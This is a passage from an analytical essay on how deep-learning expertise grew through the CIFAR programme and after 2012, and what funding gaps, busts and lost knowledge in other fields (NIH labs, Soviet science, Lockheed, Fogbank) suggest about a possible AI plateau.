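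The programme's own members have raised a more serious problem for its reputation. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng were all "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data because they believed very deep networks needed pre-training. Pre-training turned out to be unnecessary, because backpropagation could train the whole network at once with the new units, properly scaled signals and a few other tricks.

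The programme's best-known method therefore did not win ImageNet, but it may still have been worth pursuing. In the same *Nature* article, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described unsupervised learning as a catalyst for renewed interest, though supervised learning had since overshadowed it. Pre-training gave people evidence that deep networks could work when most of them had stopped trying. Bengio's laboratory also published the 2010 rule for starting weights, which made pre-training less necessary. The group had probably kept more than one kind of skill, since it could replace its own main idea within a few years.

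### What would have happened without it

We can't observe what would have happened if CIFAR had turned Hinton down, but the closest comparison, the group in Lugano, suggests that the technical result would have come anyway. By early 2011 that group, which had other funders, had fast convolutional networks, graphics chips and supervised training, which were most of what the Toronto team needed. ImageNet also existed independently of CIFAR. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all had university posts, and LeCun had decided to return to neural networks in 2002, two years before the programme began.

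Someone still had to combine these things. The Lugano group won every contest it entered in 2011 and 2012, but it did not win ImageNet in either year. LeCun knew what to do but couldn't find a student willing to do it. The 2012 result came from the one laboratory that had both the idea and a person ready to carry it out. Sutskever, who had the idea, had attended the summer schools. The number of trained young people mattered more here than any particular method, and the programme probably increased that number.

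The Lugano group's experience also suggests that good results were not enough to change the field. More than a year after the traffic sign contest, most of the vision researchers in Florence had apparently never heard of convolutional networks, partly because they cared about ImageNet and thought of digits and road signs as special cases. But Hinton also thinks the large companies reacted so quickly in 2012 because they had already seen neural networks work for speech. The speech work came from his laboratory, where students had trained deep networks by a method that later proved unnecessary.

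Without the programme, a convolutional network would probably still have won ImageNet within a few years of 2012. Chips were getting faster, the dataset was public, and too many people knew the method for it to stay unused much longer. The larger loss would have been that fewer people were ready to use the result. Salakhutdinov might have stayed at the bank, although it was a chance meeting with Hinton that brought him back, and Larochelle might have chosen a subject that was easier to publish.

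The programme seems to have helped mostly by keeping people together. It could do this on half a million dollars a year because universities in several countries were already paying the professors. The money would have achieved much less if Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had needed it to live on.

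## How the expertise spread after 2012

In January 2014, more than a year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest, Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students (*Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, MIT Technology Review, 2014). Four years later, a single deep learning course at Stanford had more than 800 students. The change over those years is a fairly good measure of how fast a small group of skilled people can grow once there is demand for them.

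Bengio was probably counting only people who could do original research on deep networks.

### Companies hire the survivors

After the ImageNet result, the Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to his work. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Hinton instead took a lawyer's advice, formed a company, DNNresearch, with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. Google won, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the price as $44 million, or almost $15 million a person.

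In December 2013 Facebook announced at NIPS that LeCun would run its new research centre (Braun, 2014). A month later Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for more than $400 million. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that about a dozen of the 50 experts in his estimate worked there, and that he thought this was the main reason Google bought it. Other members of the early CIFAR programme later took senior posts at Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm, according to Sandusky.

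Hiring an expert moves skill without adding to it, and can slow the training of new experts if the person hired stops teaching. Hinton kept his post at Toronto and worked for Google part-time. Bengio stayed at his university and planned to increase his graduate students from four to 15, partly with grants from companies that expected to run out of recruits soon. If a doctorate takes five years, four students yield less than one new expert a year, and 15 yield three.

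### Student interns

Companies had started learning the methods before they began acquiring research teams. Hinton recalled in a 2018 interview, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that two graduate students built the Toronto speech recogniser of 2009. Toronto students interned in the speech groups at Microsoft, IBM and Google. Three of them, George Dahl, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Navdeep Jaitly, co-wrote *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) with engineers from all three companies. Dahl later joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group.

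These internships resembled the staff exchanges that helped the laboratories Collins studied build lasers. The company got someone who had already made the method work, and the student got more data and computers.

Company researchers also helped find out which parts of the method mattered. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury admit in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013) that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Training was at first too slow to test these guesses. Within about four years, researchers had learned that with plenty of labelled data, pre-training mainly set the weights to a sensible scale.

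A newcomer in 2013 therefore had less to learn than one in 2009. But Deng and colleagues called the "considerable skill and experience" needed to choose settings a major barrier. The best value for one setting can depend on the others, and every trial took a lot of computation.

### Code with the settings already in it

Krizhevsky published cuda-convnet, his program for training convolutional networks on graphics chips, so other laboratories didn't have to write their own. Yangqing Jia wrote Caffe as a student at Berkeley and released it in 2013. It came with networks already trained on ImageNet, and a user could replace the last layer of one and train it briefly on a much smaller set of pictures. Because the network started from weights that worked, the user avoided many of the decisions that had taken O'Neill more than 100 hours of computing in 2006.

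Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch in 2017. Like Theano, both libraries calculate gradients automatically, but large companies paid for their upkeep. PyTorch grew out of Torch, a library that neural network researchers had used before the boom.

Free software also brought people into the field. The programmer Ryan Dahl writes on his site, tinyclouds, that after "nerding out a bit on TensorFlow" he applied to spend a year at Google Brain and was accepted.

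### Hinton's slides and the university courses

Hinton taught a free online course on Coursera in 2012. The course slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, include a lecture called "A bag of tricks" and several methods that had never appeared in a paper. The best known is RMSprop, which Hinton credits to "Tijmen Tieleman, unpublished".

RMSprop addresses the problem that gradients differ greatly in size from weight to weight, so one learning rate rarely suits them all. An older method, rprop, ignores the size of the gradient and uses only its sign. This goes wrong when a network learns from small batches of examples. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. These add up to zero, so the weight should end up roughly where it began, but rprop moves it nine steps one way and only one step back. RMSprop keeps a running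 average *m* of the squared gradient, updating it after each batch:

*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1(∂*L*/∂*w*)²

It then divides the gradient by √*m*. In the example, √*m* stays around 0.3, so the tenth step is much larger than the others and roughly cancels them.

Other researchers adopted RMSProp and needed something to cite. A library record for Tieleman (2012), *Lecture 6.5‐rmsprop*, lists the Coursera lecture with a volume and page number, like a journal article. Ten years earlier, the method might have stayed in Toronto until a visiting researcher learned it there.

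The slides also contain a mistake. Hinton says that units with many inputs need smaller starting weights, but his rule multiplies by the square root of the number of inputs where it should divide. For a unit with 100 inputs, this makes the weights 100 times too large. A student who copied the formula without understanding why the weights should be smaller could miss the mistake and end up with a network that didn't learn.

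Universities quickly expanded their AI teaching. The Stanford Daily's *The rise of AI in Stanford’s CS curricula* (2021) reports that Stanford had 25 AI classes at the start of the 2010s and 77 at the end. Enrolment in the main machine learning course, originally meant for doctoral students, rose from 318 to 869. Karpathy, then a doctoral student who also interned at Google and DeepMind, designed a course on convolutional networks that grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. Stanford put its notes, assignments and lectures online, and teachers elsewhere adapted them, as in *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2017).

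### Retraining physicists and engineers

Google announced a one-year residency in October 2015 for people who wanted to start a career in deep learning research. According to Google (2018), the first class had 27 people, whose backgrounds included physics, mathematics and neuroscience. One of them, Melody Guan, says in Metz and Liu (2017), *The Google Brain Residency Program*, that the residency was her first exposure to both deep learning and serious programming. Another, Colin Raffel, writes in *My year at Brain* that the program has been described as like a year of a PhD, but at Google.

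Google also retrained its own staff. In 2016 it was placing 18 engineers a year with expert mentors for six months, 9to5Google reported. Jeff Dean, who led its machine learning work, estimated that about 10 per cent of Google's 25,000 developers were proficient in machine learning. He thought most of the others could learn, and said the mathematics was "not that sophisticated" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016).

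The residency and the mentoring scheme together took 45 people a year, nearly as many as Bengio's estimate for the whole world in 2014. But a company that wanted thousands of practitioners couldn't train them all this way. According to FactorDaily's *If data is the new oil*, Google had put 18,000 employees through an internal course by about the end of 2017, compared with about 1,000 who had any machine learning skills in 2012. Most of the 18,000 presumably learned to use the methods, which is much easier than inventing new ones or working out why a difficult training run has failed.

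Existing machine learning researchers were the other obvious recruits, since they already knew most of the mathematics and programming. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 people who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, comparing each person's new papers with their earlier ones. The most prolific researchers and those in long-standing teams changed direction less. Teams that adapted often did so by bringing in new co-authors.

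Bao and colleagues also found that researchers who stayed close to their old work did not clearly lose citations until after 2015. Established professors therefore had little immediate reason to retrain, while students choosing a first subject had no earlier work to give up. However, the study measures any change of subject, so it can't show how many of these researchers learned to train neural networks.

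### How many people, and how fast

Estimates of the workforce around 2017 ranged from under 10,000 people to 300,000, mostly because they counted different things. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) explains the methods behind several of them. One is by the Chinese company Tencent, and the rest are by Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio co-founded.

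| Estimate | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years |
| About 5,000 | People publishing and presenting research at the cutting edge |
| About 22,000 | People on LinkedIn with a PhD earned since 2015, relevant technical terms and programming skills |
| At most 90,000 | The same search without the 2015 limit |
| 200,000 to 300,000 | Tencent's figure for researchers and industry practitioners |

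The LinkedIn searches miss people who don't use the site, particularly in China and Japan, and people who learned without a doctorate. They also include people who simply listed a fashionable skill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Element AI considered only about a quarter of the 22,000 people it counted experienced enough to help turn research into applications. Element AI sold AI services to companies that couldn't hire their own experts, so it benefited if expertise looked scarce.

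Growth rates are a little easier to estimate than totals. If a group grows from *N*₀ to *N*₁ in *t* years, its doubling time is *t* · ln 2 / ln(*N*₁/*N*₀). The figures below come from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS; 2025), Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* and Element AI (2019).

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS attendance, 2012 to 2018 | 1,676 to 8,648 | 2.5 years |
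| NeurIPS submissions, 2012 to 2018 | 1,397 to 4,856 | 3.3 years |
| Attendance at six large AI conferences, 2011 to 2018 | 21% a year | 3.6 years |
| Authors at 21 AI conferences, 2015 to 2018 | Up 36% | 6.8 years |
| Specialists found online, 2018 to 2019 | 22,064 to 36,524 | 1.4 years |

None of these measures is very good. NeurIPS attendance includes recruiters and curious visitors, but it can also understate demand. In 2018 submissions rose by half but attendance rose by only 8 per cent, probably because the venue was full. The online count may have grown partly because more people started calling themselves specialists. If Element AI kept 2015 as its starting year, the second search also covered an extra year of graduates. The doubling time for NeurIPS attendance also depends on the starting year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) places the switch to deep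 learning between 2009 and 2012, and starting in 2010 lengthens the doubling time to three years.

The number of people who could train deep networks must have grown faster than these fields as a whole, because such people were a small minority in 2012. If a tenth of NeurIPS attendees worked on neural networks in 2012 and 60 per cent did in 2018, their number grew from about 170 to 5,200, doubling roughly every 15 months. Both shares are guesses, and shares of 20 and 50 per cent would instead give a doubling time of about 20 months. A reasonable estimate of the doubling time is therefore one to two years for neural network researchers and two to four years for the wider field.

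The speed at which the expertise spread depended on having many people who were already partly trained. A physicist who joined Google's residency, for example, already had years of mathematics. Most of the growth therefore came from people with related skills who retrained, and the field would have grown much more slowly if it had needed to train school-leavers from the start.

### Whether people were the bottleneck

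High pay suggests that skilled people were scarce throughout these years. Around the start of 2014, the head of Microsoft's research division said that deep learning experts could earn as much as some first-year NFL quarterbacks. In 2017 the New York Times reported that typical specialists, including some without doctorates, could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock (quoted in Feldman 2017, *AI Engineers Commanding Six-Figure Salaries*). It cited nine people who worked for major technology companies or had job offers from them. These figures describe pay at the richest employers, and they also reflect how much money those companies expected to make from AI. Element AI's search suggested that about 3,000 of the 22,000 specialists it found were looking for work, which would be surprising in a severe shortage, though some may have wanted better jobs.

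In 2012 and the next few years, the main bottleneck was probably people. Almost any laboratory could have afforded the chips behind the ImageNet result, and the photographs were free to researchers, but LeCun had lacked a student willing to try it. Google then paid $44 million for three people who had no product.

But computing power was already starting to matter more. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that Google had attracted Hinton by offering to let him run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. A university researcher with the same expertise might be unable to try the same experiments.

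By about 2018, the shortage of people who could apply neural networks to ordinary tasks had probably eased a good deal. A programmer could take a free course, download a trained network and adapt it to a new task. Employers still complained of a shortage. Jean-François Gagné, the chief executive of Element AI, said in 2018 that it was slowing his company's growth and that new university programmes would take at least three or four years to help.

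Researchers who could lead original work remained scarce for longer. Element AI found that the number of people publishing at leading conferences rose by 36 per cent in three years, while course enrolments grew much faster. A student could learn to use TensorFlow in a few months, but a doctorate took about five years, so many who started when the boom began were just finishing in 2018.

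## What happens to experts when funding stops: evidence from other fields

Between 2012 and 2018, money drew people into neural networks faster than universities could train them. The effects of losing funding are harder to document because histories of neural networks rely mostly on the people who came back. Other fields have better records, including tax files, payrolls and factory accounts, which economists have used to follow people through funding gaps and busts.

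### A three-month gap in a laboratory's grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports many medical laboratories through a grant called the R01. It usually lasts four or five years, and then the head of the laboratory has to apply to renew it. Sometimes NIH renews the grant but the money arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) treated these delays as a natural experiment. It covered only grants that NIH renewed, so none of the laboratories had lost its funding for good. About a fifth of the grants had a gap of more than 30 days, and the typical gap was 88 days.

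Tham and colleagues linked the laboratories' payrolls to tax records, then compared people whose laboratory had a funding gap with people whose laboratory was paid on time. Their sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that relied on a single R01 grant, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories that had several.

In laboratories with a single grant, a funding gap raised the chance that a person had no earnings in the United States by three percentage points. The increase appeared immediately and was still there five years later. It was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs but only 0.3 points for professors. In laboratories with several grants, a gap had no measurable effect on anyone's employment, probably because the head could pay salaries from another grant.

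About half of the extra people who left after a funding gap, and 70 per cent of the students and postdocs among them, were missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. Most of the extra leavers were not publishing either. Those who stayed in American jobs after a gap earned about 20 per cent less than their peers, which suggests that companies were not luring people away with better offers. They were also more likely to move to another university job, and no more likely to move into industry.

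These numbers are small for any one laboratory. An interrupted single-grant laboratory had eight or nine people, so three percentage points means one extra long-term departure for every four laboratories. A gap also lowered the chance of working at a university by five points at first, but the difference disappeared after two years because people in the other laboratories were leaving too. Much of the effect was therefore that people left sooner, which can still hurt a team because someone who leaves two years early has less time to teach a successor. One laboratory head said a technician had already taken another job by the time the money came through.

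The estimated effect on leaving American employment was larger for short gaps (4.5 points) than for gaps of more than 90 days (1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero), although longer gaps should do more harm. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities struggle to cover even a short gap. The sample may also be too small for fine comparisons. The census took place in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when some foreign researchers may have gone home temporarily.

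The larger problem is that only some laboratories had a funding gap at any one time. A laboratory head told the researchers that "people who are good get picked up by other labs", but that can happen only if other labs are hiring. When a whole field loses its funding, most labs aren't hiring, so the losses would probably be larger.

The recent American research cuts are closer to that situation, but it is too early to know how many people they have driven out. *Science under Threat* (2026) reports that 1,996 National Science Foundation grants had been cancelled or suspended by January 2026, but it examines whether economists began to avoid politically sensitive topics and doesn't measure departures. In a November 2025 talk reported by the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing in *Will cuts in science funding and immigration crackdowns spur a U.S. brain*, the economist Ina Ganguli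 described widespread concern about an exodus. About a quarter of scientists with American doctorates leave the country within 15 years anyway, and the share is higher in AI, so an increase may take time to show up.

Private donors have tried to fill part of the gap. According to Social Science Space's *SSRC Stands Up Economic Research Rescue Fund for Researchers Hurt by NSF* (2025), the Social Science Research Council offered economists up to $250,000 each, though it expected most to request $25,000 to $50,000. The council said philanthropy could replace only a tiny fraction of the lost money. Ganguli studies an earlier rescue fund, which followed a much larger collapse and paid much smaller sums.

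### Five hundred dollars for Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, public money for its science almost disappeared. Some scientists earned $7 a month and others went unpaid. By 1993, according to Russian government estimates, the number of researchers had fallen by 31 per cent in industry and 35 per cent in higher education. In the Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place, it had fallen by only 6.5 per cent. These headcounts probably understate the loss, because a scientist could keep a post at an institute that had no supplies and earn a living elsewhere.

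In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for the region's scientists. His foundation wanted to pay people quickly, so it offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist with at least three papers in listed journals since 1988. The money went out four months after the announcement.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used this rule as a natural experiment to estimate the effects of the grants. Two physicists might each have published three papers, but one published her earliest in 1988 and qualifies, while the other published his in 1987 and doesn't. Because they are otherwise much alike, a later difference across many such pairs is probably due to the grant.

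Not everyone who qualified applied, and Ganguli had to reconstruct eligibility from an imperfect database. Being on the right side of the line therefore raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. She corrected for this roughly as follows:

effect of a grant = (difference in outcome at the line) / (difference in share with a grant at the line)

Ganguli counted scientists as still in science if they published at least one paper between 1998 and 2002. About half of those just below the line met that standard, and she estimated that a grant raised the rate by 40 percentage points. By the formula, this corresponds to a difference of about six points between everyone just above the line and everyone just below it. Dividing by 0.15 also multiplies any error in that difference by almost seven, so the 40-point estimate is much less certain than it looks. A second comparison,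 which counts everyone who was eligible whether or not they got the money, gives a safer lower bound of 20 per cent more papers a year.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, covers more than 28,000 grantees and has similar conclusions. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff, and the effects lasted well after the money ran out. A grant may have helped scientists keep working until conditions improved, or led them to expect more funding later. The cost was about $100 per extra paper, according to the 2011 draft.

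In the draft, the grants kept people in science outside Moscow but had no such effect in Moscow, where other jobs paid better and foreign funders were easier to find. There, they seem to have reduced emigration instead. The foundation also gave $1,000 each to the teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. The team leaders published more, but they may also have become more likely to emigrate, perhaps because continued output made it easier to find a job abroad.

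Ganguli's results apply to ordinary scientists, because the people near the cutoff had only two or three papers in the qualifying period. Her sample includes only people who had published in 1992 or 1993, so it leaves out anyone who gave up immediately. The grants had a high return partly because the Soviet Union had already trained a huge number of scientists, much as CIFAR's money went further because universities were already paying the professors.

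Despite this success, leading scientists left for posts abroad and thousands of others left science altogether (Dezhina and Graham 2002). Soros had meant his foundation to be a stopgap, and Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that he cut it back after about three years, even though other donors had not taken over. Dezhina and Graham date the "traumatic period" of Russian science to 1992–1999, and in 2002 they were still unsure whether Russian science had begun to recover.

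### Workers who joined the dot-com boom

The technology bust of 2000–2001 is the most obvious precedent for a financial bust in AI. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2019) used French payroll records to follow skilled workers who started their careers in information and communication technology during the late-1990s boom. These workers started on wages 5 per cent higher than those of similar people who began in other sectors, but fifteen years later they earned 6 per cent less than that group.

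Neither the crash nor an influx of weaker recruits explains the gap well. Job losses don't account for it. Employers can't have been very selective during the boom, since Hombert and Matray (2021) report in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* that a third of all skilled people entering the French labour market at the time joined the sector. But the spread of wages is not what one would expect if weaker recruits were the cause.

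Hombert and Matray think the workers' skills went out of date because the sector soon replaced the technologies they had learned early in their careers. In the latest version of the research, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), they add that investors during the boom put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers would later lose the most.

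This loss differs from the others here because most of these people kept working. Their skills lost value because the technology moved on, and a bust that slowed the technology might have preserved that value. Wages are also only an indirect measure of skill. A programmer who earns 6 per cent less than an equally able accountant may still be an excellent programmer, and the payroll data can't show whether she could still do the work she did in 1999.

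### Experience as a stock that decays

Factories offer a more direct measure because they record the hours of work each product takes. Lockheed built about 250 of its L-1011 airliners between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. The economist Lanier Benkard used the company's labour records in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) to estimate how fast an organisation loses its experience.

Economists usually describe learning in a factory with a curve:

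*H* = *A* · *E*^(−θ)

Here *H* is the hours of work per aircraft, *E* is experience, *A* is a constant and θ sets how much experience helps. In the simplest version, *E* is the number of aircraft built so far, so it can only rise. Benkard let it decay as well:

*Eₜ*₊₁ = δ*Eₜ* + *qₜ*

Each month the factory keeps a fraction δ of its experience and adds *qₜ*, the number of aircraft it built. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, which means the company was losing about 4 per cent of its experience a month, or 39 per cent a year.

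Suppose an aircraft factory stops production completely, and that doubling its experience cuts the hours per aircraft by a fifth, an often-quoted figure.

| Time without production | Experience left | Increase in hours per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 8% |
| 1 year | 61% | 17% |
| 2 years | 38% | 37% |
| 5 years | 9% | 120% |

After five years the factory has lost over nine-tenths of its experience, but each aircraft takes only a little more than twice as long to build, because the experience gained last saved relatively few hours. Losing most of the experience is therefore less serious than it sounds, at least when the loss only slows work. It is worse when the work can fail completely, as when a laser doesn't fire.

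The model also implies that a team can lose experience without stopping production. If a factory builds *q* aircraft every month, its experience settles at *q*/(1 − δ), or 25*q*. If it halves production, its experience gradually halves too, and in this example hours per aircraft rise by a quarter. Something like this happened at Lockheed, where hours per aircraft fell at first, then rose in the second half of the 1970s, when annual production dropped from about 40 to fewer than ten.

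By the same arithmetic, once production returns to its old rate, every 17 months the factory regains half of the experience it still lacks.

Lockheed's records don't prove that forgetting was the whole cause. The company introduced a shorter version of the aircraft in the late 1970s, and some of the extra hours came from learning to build it. Benkard allowed for this by letting experience carry over only partly from one version to another, but the two effects are hard to separate on a single production line.

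Estimates for other products vary a lot. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War lost 25 per cent of their experience a month, which would leave 3 per cent after a year. The economist Peter Thompson later reanalysed the programme and estimated a loss of roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. Some production lines show no forgetting at all. A rate of 4 per cent a month is plausible for work done largely by hand in big teams, but it doesn't apply to all skills.

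It is also unclear why experience is lost. Workers may forget what they know, or take it with them when they leave. Argote and her colleagues found that the loss in the shipyards was not significantly linked to hiring and firing. Some of the knowledge may therefore have been in how people worked together, which a yard can lose by rearranging its staff.

### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If governments deliberately stopped design work and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A country could build them again, but this would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

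Part of their case is historical. They wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first thought the hard part was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

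Later programmes partly support the argument. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos during the war, yet it took from early 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb. The Americans had needed about three years from scratch, though with far more money. So people who had worked on the original bomb still had to work out a lot again, but they succeeded.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also relied on the recollections of weapons designers, who had an interest in the conclusion because designers are harder to lay off if nobody can write down their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi's main claim remains untested, since no country has yet stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation and then tried to start again. Ritchie (2023) takes up the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, but treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one of several things that would make disarmament hard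 to reverse, along with the loss of materials and institutions.

The closest thing to a test is the case of Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped, but needed more when it decided to refurbish the warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

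NNSA recognised the danger in advance. It planned to build a new plant early, practise on an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, NNSA didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and the substitute, which was cheaper and easier to make, came late in the programme. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The actual delay may have been longer, since the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) cites a Los Angeles Times report that the Navy still hadn't received any refurbished warheads by late May 2009.

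*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009) describes one of the technical problems. The new plant followed the old process, but the product was wrong because modern cleaning methods removed an essential impurity that the original raw material had contained. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records and a few retired experts might not have been enough. The length of the electrical lead in Collins's laser was a similar case, but visitors to a working laboratory could copy it without knowing that it mattered, whereas by the 2000s there was no working Fogbank plant to visit.

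GAO put much of the blame for Fogbank's one-year delay and $69 million in extra costs on management, although Fogbank is now a famous example of lost knowledge. GAO thought NNSA might have avoided both problems by carrying out its own plan. Refurbishing an earlier warhead, the W87, had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, and GAO traced many of those problems to poor management too. By comparison, Fogbank's overruns were not extraordinary for a material that hardly anyone still knew how to make.

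A government can stop an activity and keep many of the people, as the rest of the weapons programme shows. In its budget law for 1994, Congress required a programme to look after the existing weapons without nuclear tests. Several weapons factories closed, but three design laboratories and four factories kept working, and NNSA estimates that it spent $2.1 billion on refurbishment alone between 2003 and 2008. This spending maintained the skills that refurbishment used, but Fogbank had dropped out of use before the programme began.

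### Comparing the cases

| Case | Length of interruption | People lost | What was on paper | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical laboratories | Typically 88 days | 3 in 100 extra, 6 in 100 among students and postdocs | Published papers, some laboratory methods | The extra leavers had not returned after five years |
| Soviet science | Most of the 1990s | About a third in industry and universities by 1993, far fewer in the Academy | Published papers | Still uncertain after ten years |
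| French ICT workers | None for most people | Not measured | Manuals for technologies that went out of date | Wages still behind after 15 years |
| L-1011 airliner | Several years of low production | Not measured | Full drawings and procedures | Half the gap every 17 months at the old production rate |
| Fogbank | About two decades | Nearly everyone | Few records | At least five years, including a delay of a year or more |

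The five-year figure for Fogbank is a minimum, and it covers the whole W76 refurbishment. NNSA was already starting research and development on the refurbishment by July 2003, and it had other problems to solve besides Fogbank.

The length of an interruption is a poor guide to the damage it does. A three-month gap drove some people out of American science for at least five years, while LeCun returned to neural networks after six years away. He had a salary and interesting work in the meantime, and a postdoc on a lapsed grant may have neither. Having such work during an interruption therefore seems to matter more than how long the interruption lasts, although no single study here tests this directly.

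Written records helped less than one might expect. Lockheed had complete drawings for its airliner but still needed more hours to build each aircraft after production slowed. Records probably allow work to continue slowly when it would otherwise stop. Lockheed kept delivering aircraft, while NNSA, which lacked complete records, had to do new research before it could make its material.

The number of people who leave also doesn't fully measure what a field loses. Two years after the Soviet collapse, about two-thirds of university and industrial researchers were still in their posts, but Russian science went on declining for years. Few people left the medical laboratories, but the departures were concentrated among those who would later have run laboratories.

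### Which findings should apply to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that junior people leave first. This happened in the medical laboratories, and it matches what Haigh reported about AI after the 1980s and what Bengio remembered about his students. A second source of money should also help protect AI laboratories, as a second grant helped protect medical ones. An AI laboratory inside a company with other profitable products is in a similar position to a medical laboratory with several R01s, while a start-up that depends on its next round of investment is more like a laboratory with one.

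The success of the Soviet grants is less transferable to AI. The grants worked where people had few other ways to make a living, but they did not keep people in science in Moscow, where better-paid work was available. Most AI researchers in rich countries have even better alternatives, and their annual salaries are hundreds of times the $500 grant. Small grants could still help students and academics in a downturn, especially if the money arrives quickly, but they would probably not keep an industrial team together.

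Benkard's rate of 4 per cent a month does not apply directly to AI. Assembling an airliner involves thousands of manual tasks that workers do more slowly without practice, whereas software does most of the repetitive work in a training run. The general form of the model is still useful, because frontier training also depends on large teams that improve with practice. It implies that a team that does one big run every two years may be losing skill even though it never stops working.

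Fogbank is an even poorer guide to the software side of AI. An AI company can keep an exact copy of its code, data and finished model, and years later somebody can run the code again and compare the results number by number. NNSA could not copy its old plant. If the code depends on an accidental detail that nobody noticed, the copy contains that detail too, just as the original raw material for Fogbank contained the impurity.

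This advantage has limits. Old code can fail silently on newer software, and it sometimes needs chips that nobody sells any more. A company also has to decide to keep everything, and one that is going bankrupt may not. Chips are physical products made in secretive factories, so chip-making resembles Fogbank much more than training a model does.

Like weapons labs, the leading AI companies keep much of their knowledge secret. They publish little about how they train their largest models, so outsiders can't easily replace a training team that breaks up. But an engineer who leaves an AI company can use most of her general skill at the next one, and usually does, whereas a weapons designer who did the same in another country would be committing a serious crime. When an AI team breaks up, its knowledge is therefore more likely to spread than a weapons team's, provided that somebody else is still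 hiring people to train models.

If the pattern in the French wage data holds for AI, the skills of people who leave the field may go out of date more slowly during a plateau than during a boom. The French workers lost ground because their technology kept changing, and AI has recently been changing much faster than most of the software industry did in the 1990s. An AI specialist who stops learning for two years during a boom falls a long way behind, but would have less to catch up on after a plateau, even if their skills had become rusty.

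## Who holds AI expertise in 2026 and what a plateau would do to them

AI progress has not stalled as of December 2026, so a plateau, a financial bust or an agreed pause is still only a possibility. Any of these would affect a very different field from the neural network research of around 2000. Far more people can now train a network, and free software does much of what researchers once had to learn from one another. But the most advanced skills have moved into a few companies and depend on very expensive equipment.

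### How many people, and where they work

Paper counts were once a rough guide to the size of a field, but AI has made them almost useless for this. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The number of machine learning researchers can't have tripled in a year, so most of the growth must come from people using AI to write more papers. These figures come from *Explaining the New Policies*, in which the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describe a similar problem.

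An open letter gives a better idea of how many people work at the most important companies. Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, and it has 1,171 signatures. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, when the letter was published, that the signatories work at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories is about 70 per cent of the attendance at NIPS in 2012, and many of their colleagues presumably didn't sign. But employees of these companies do many different jobs, so this isn't a count of people who train models.

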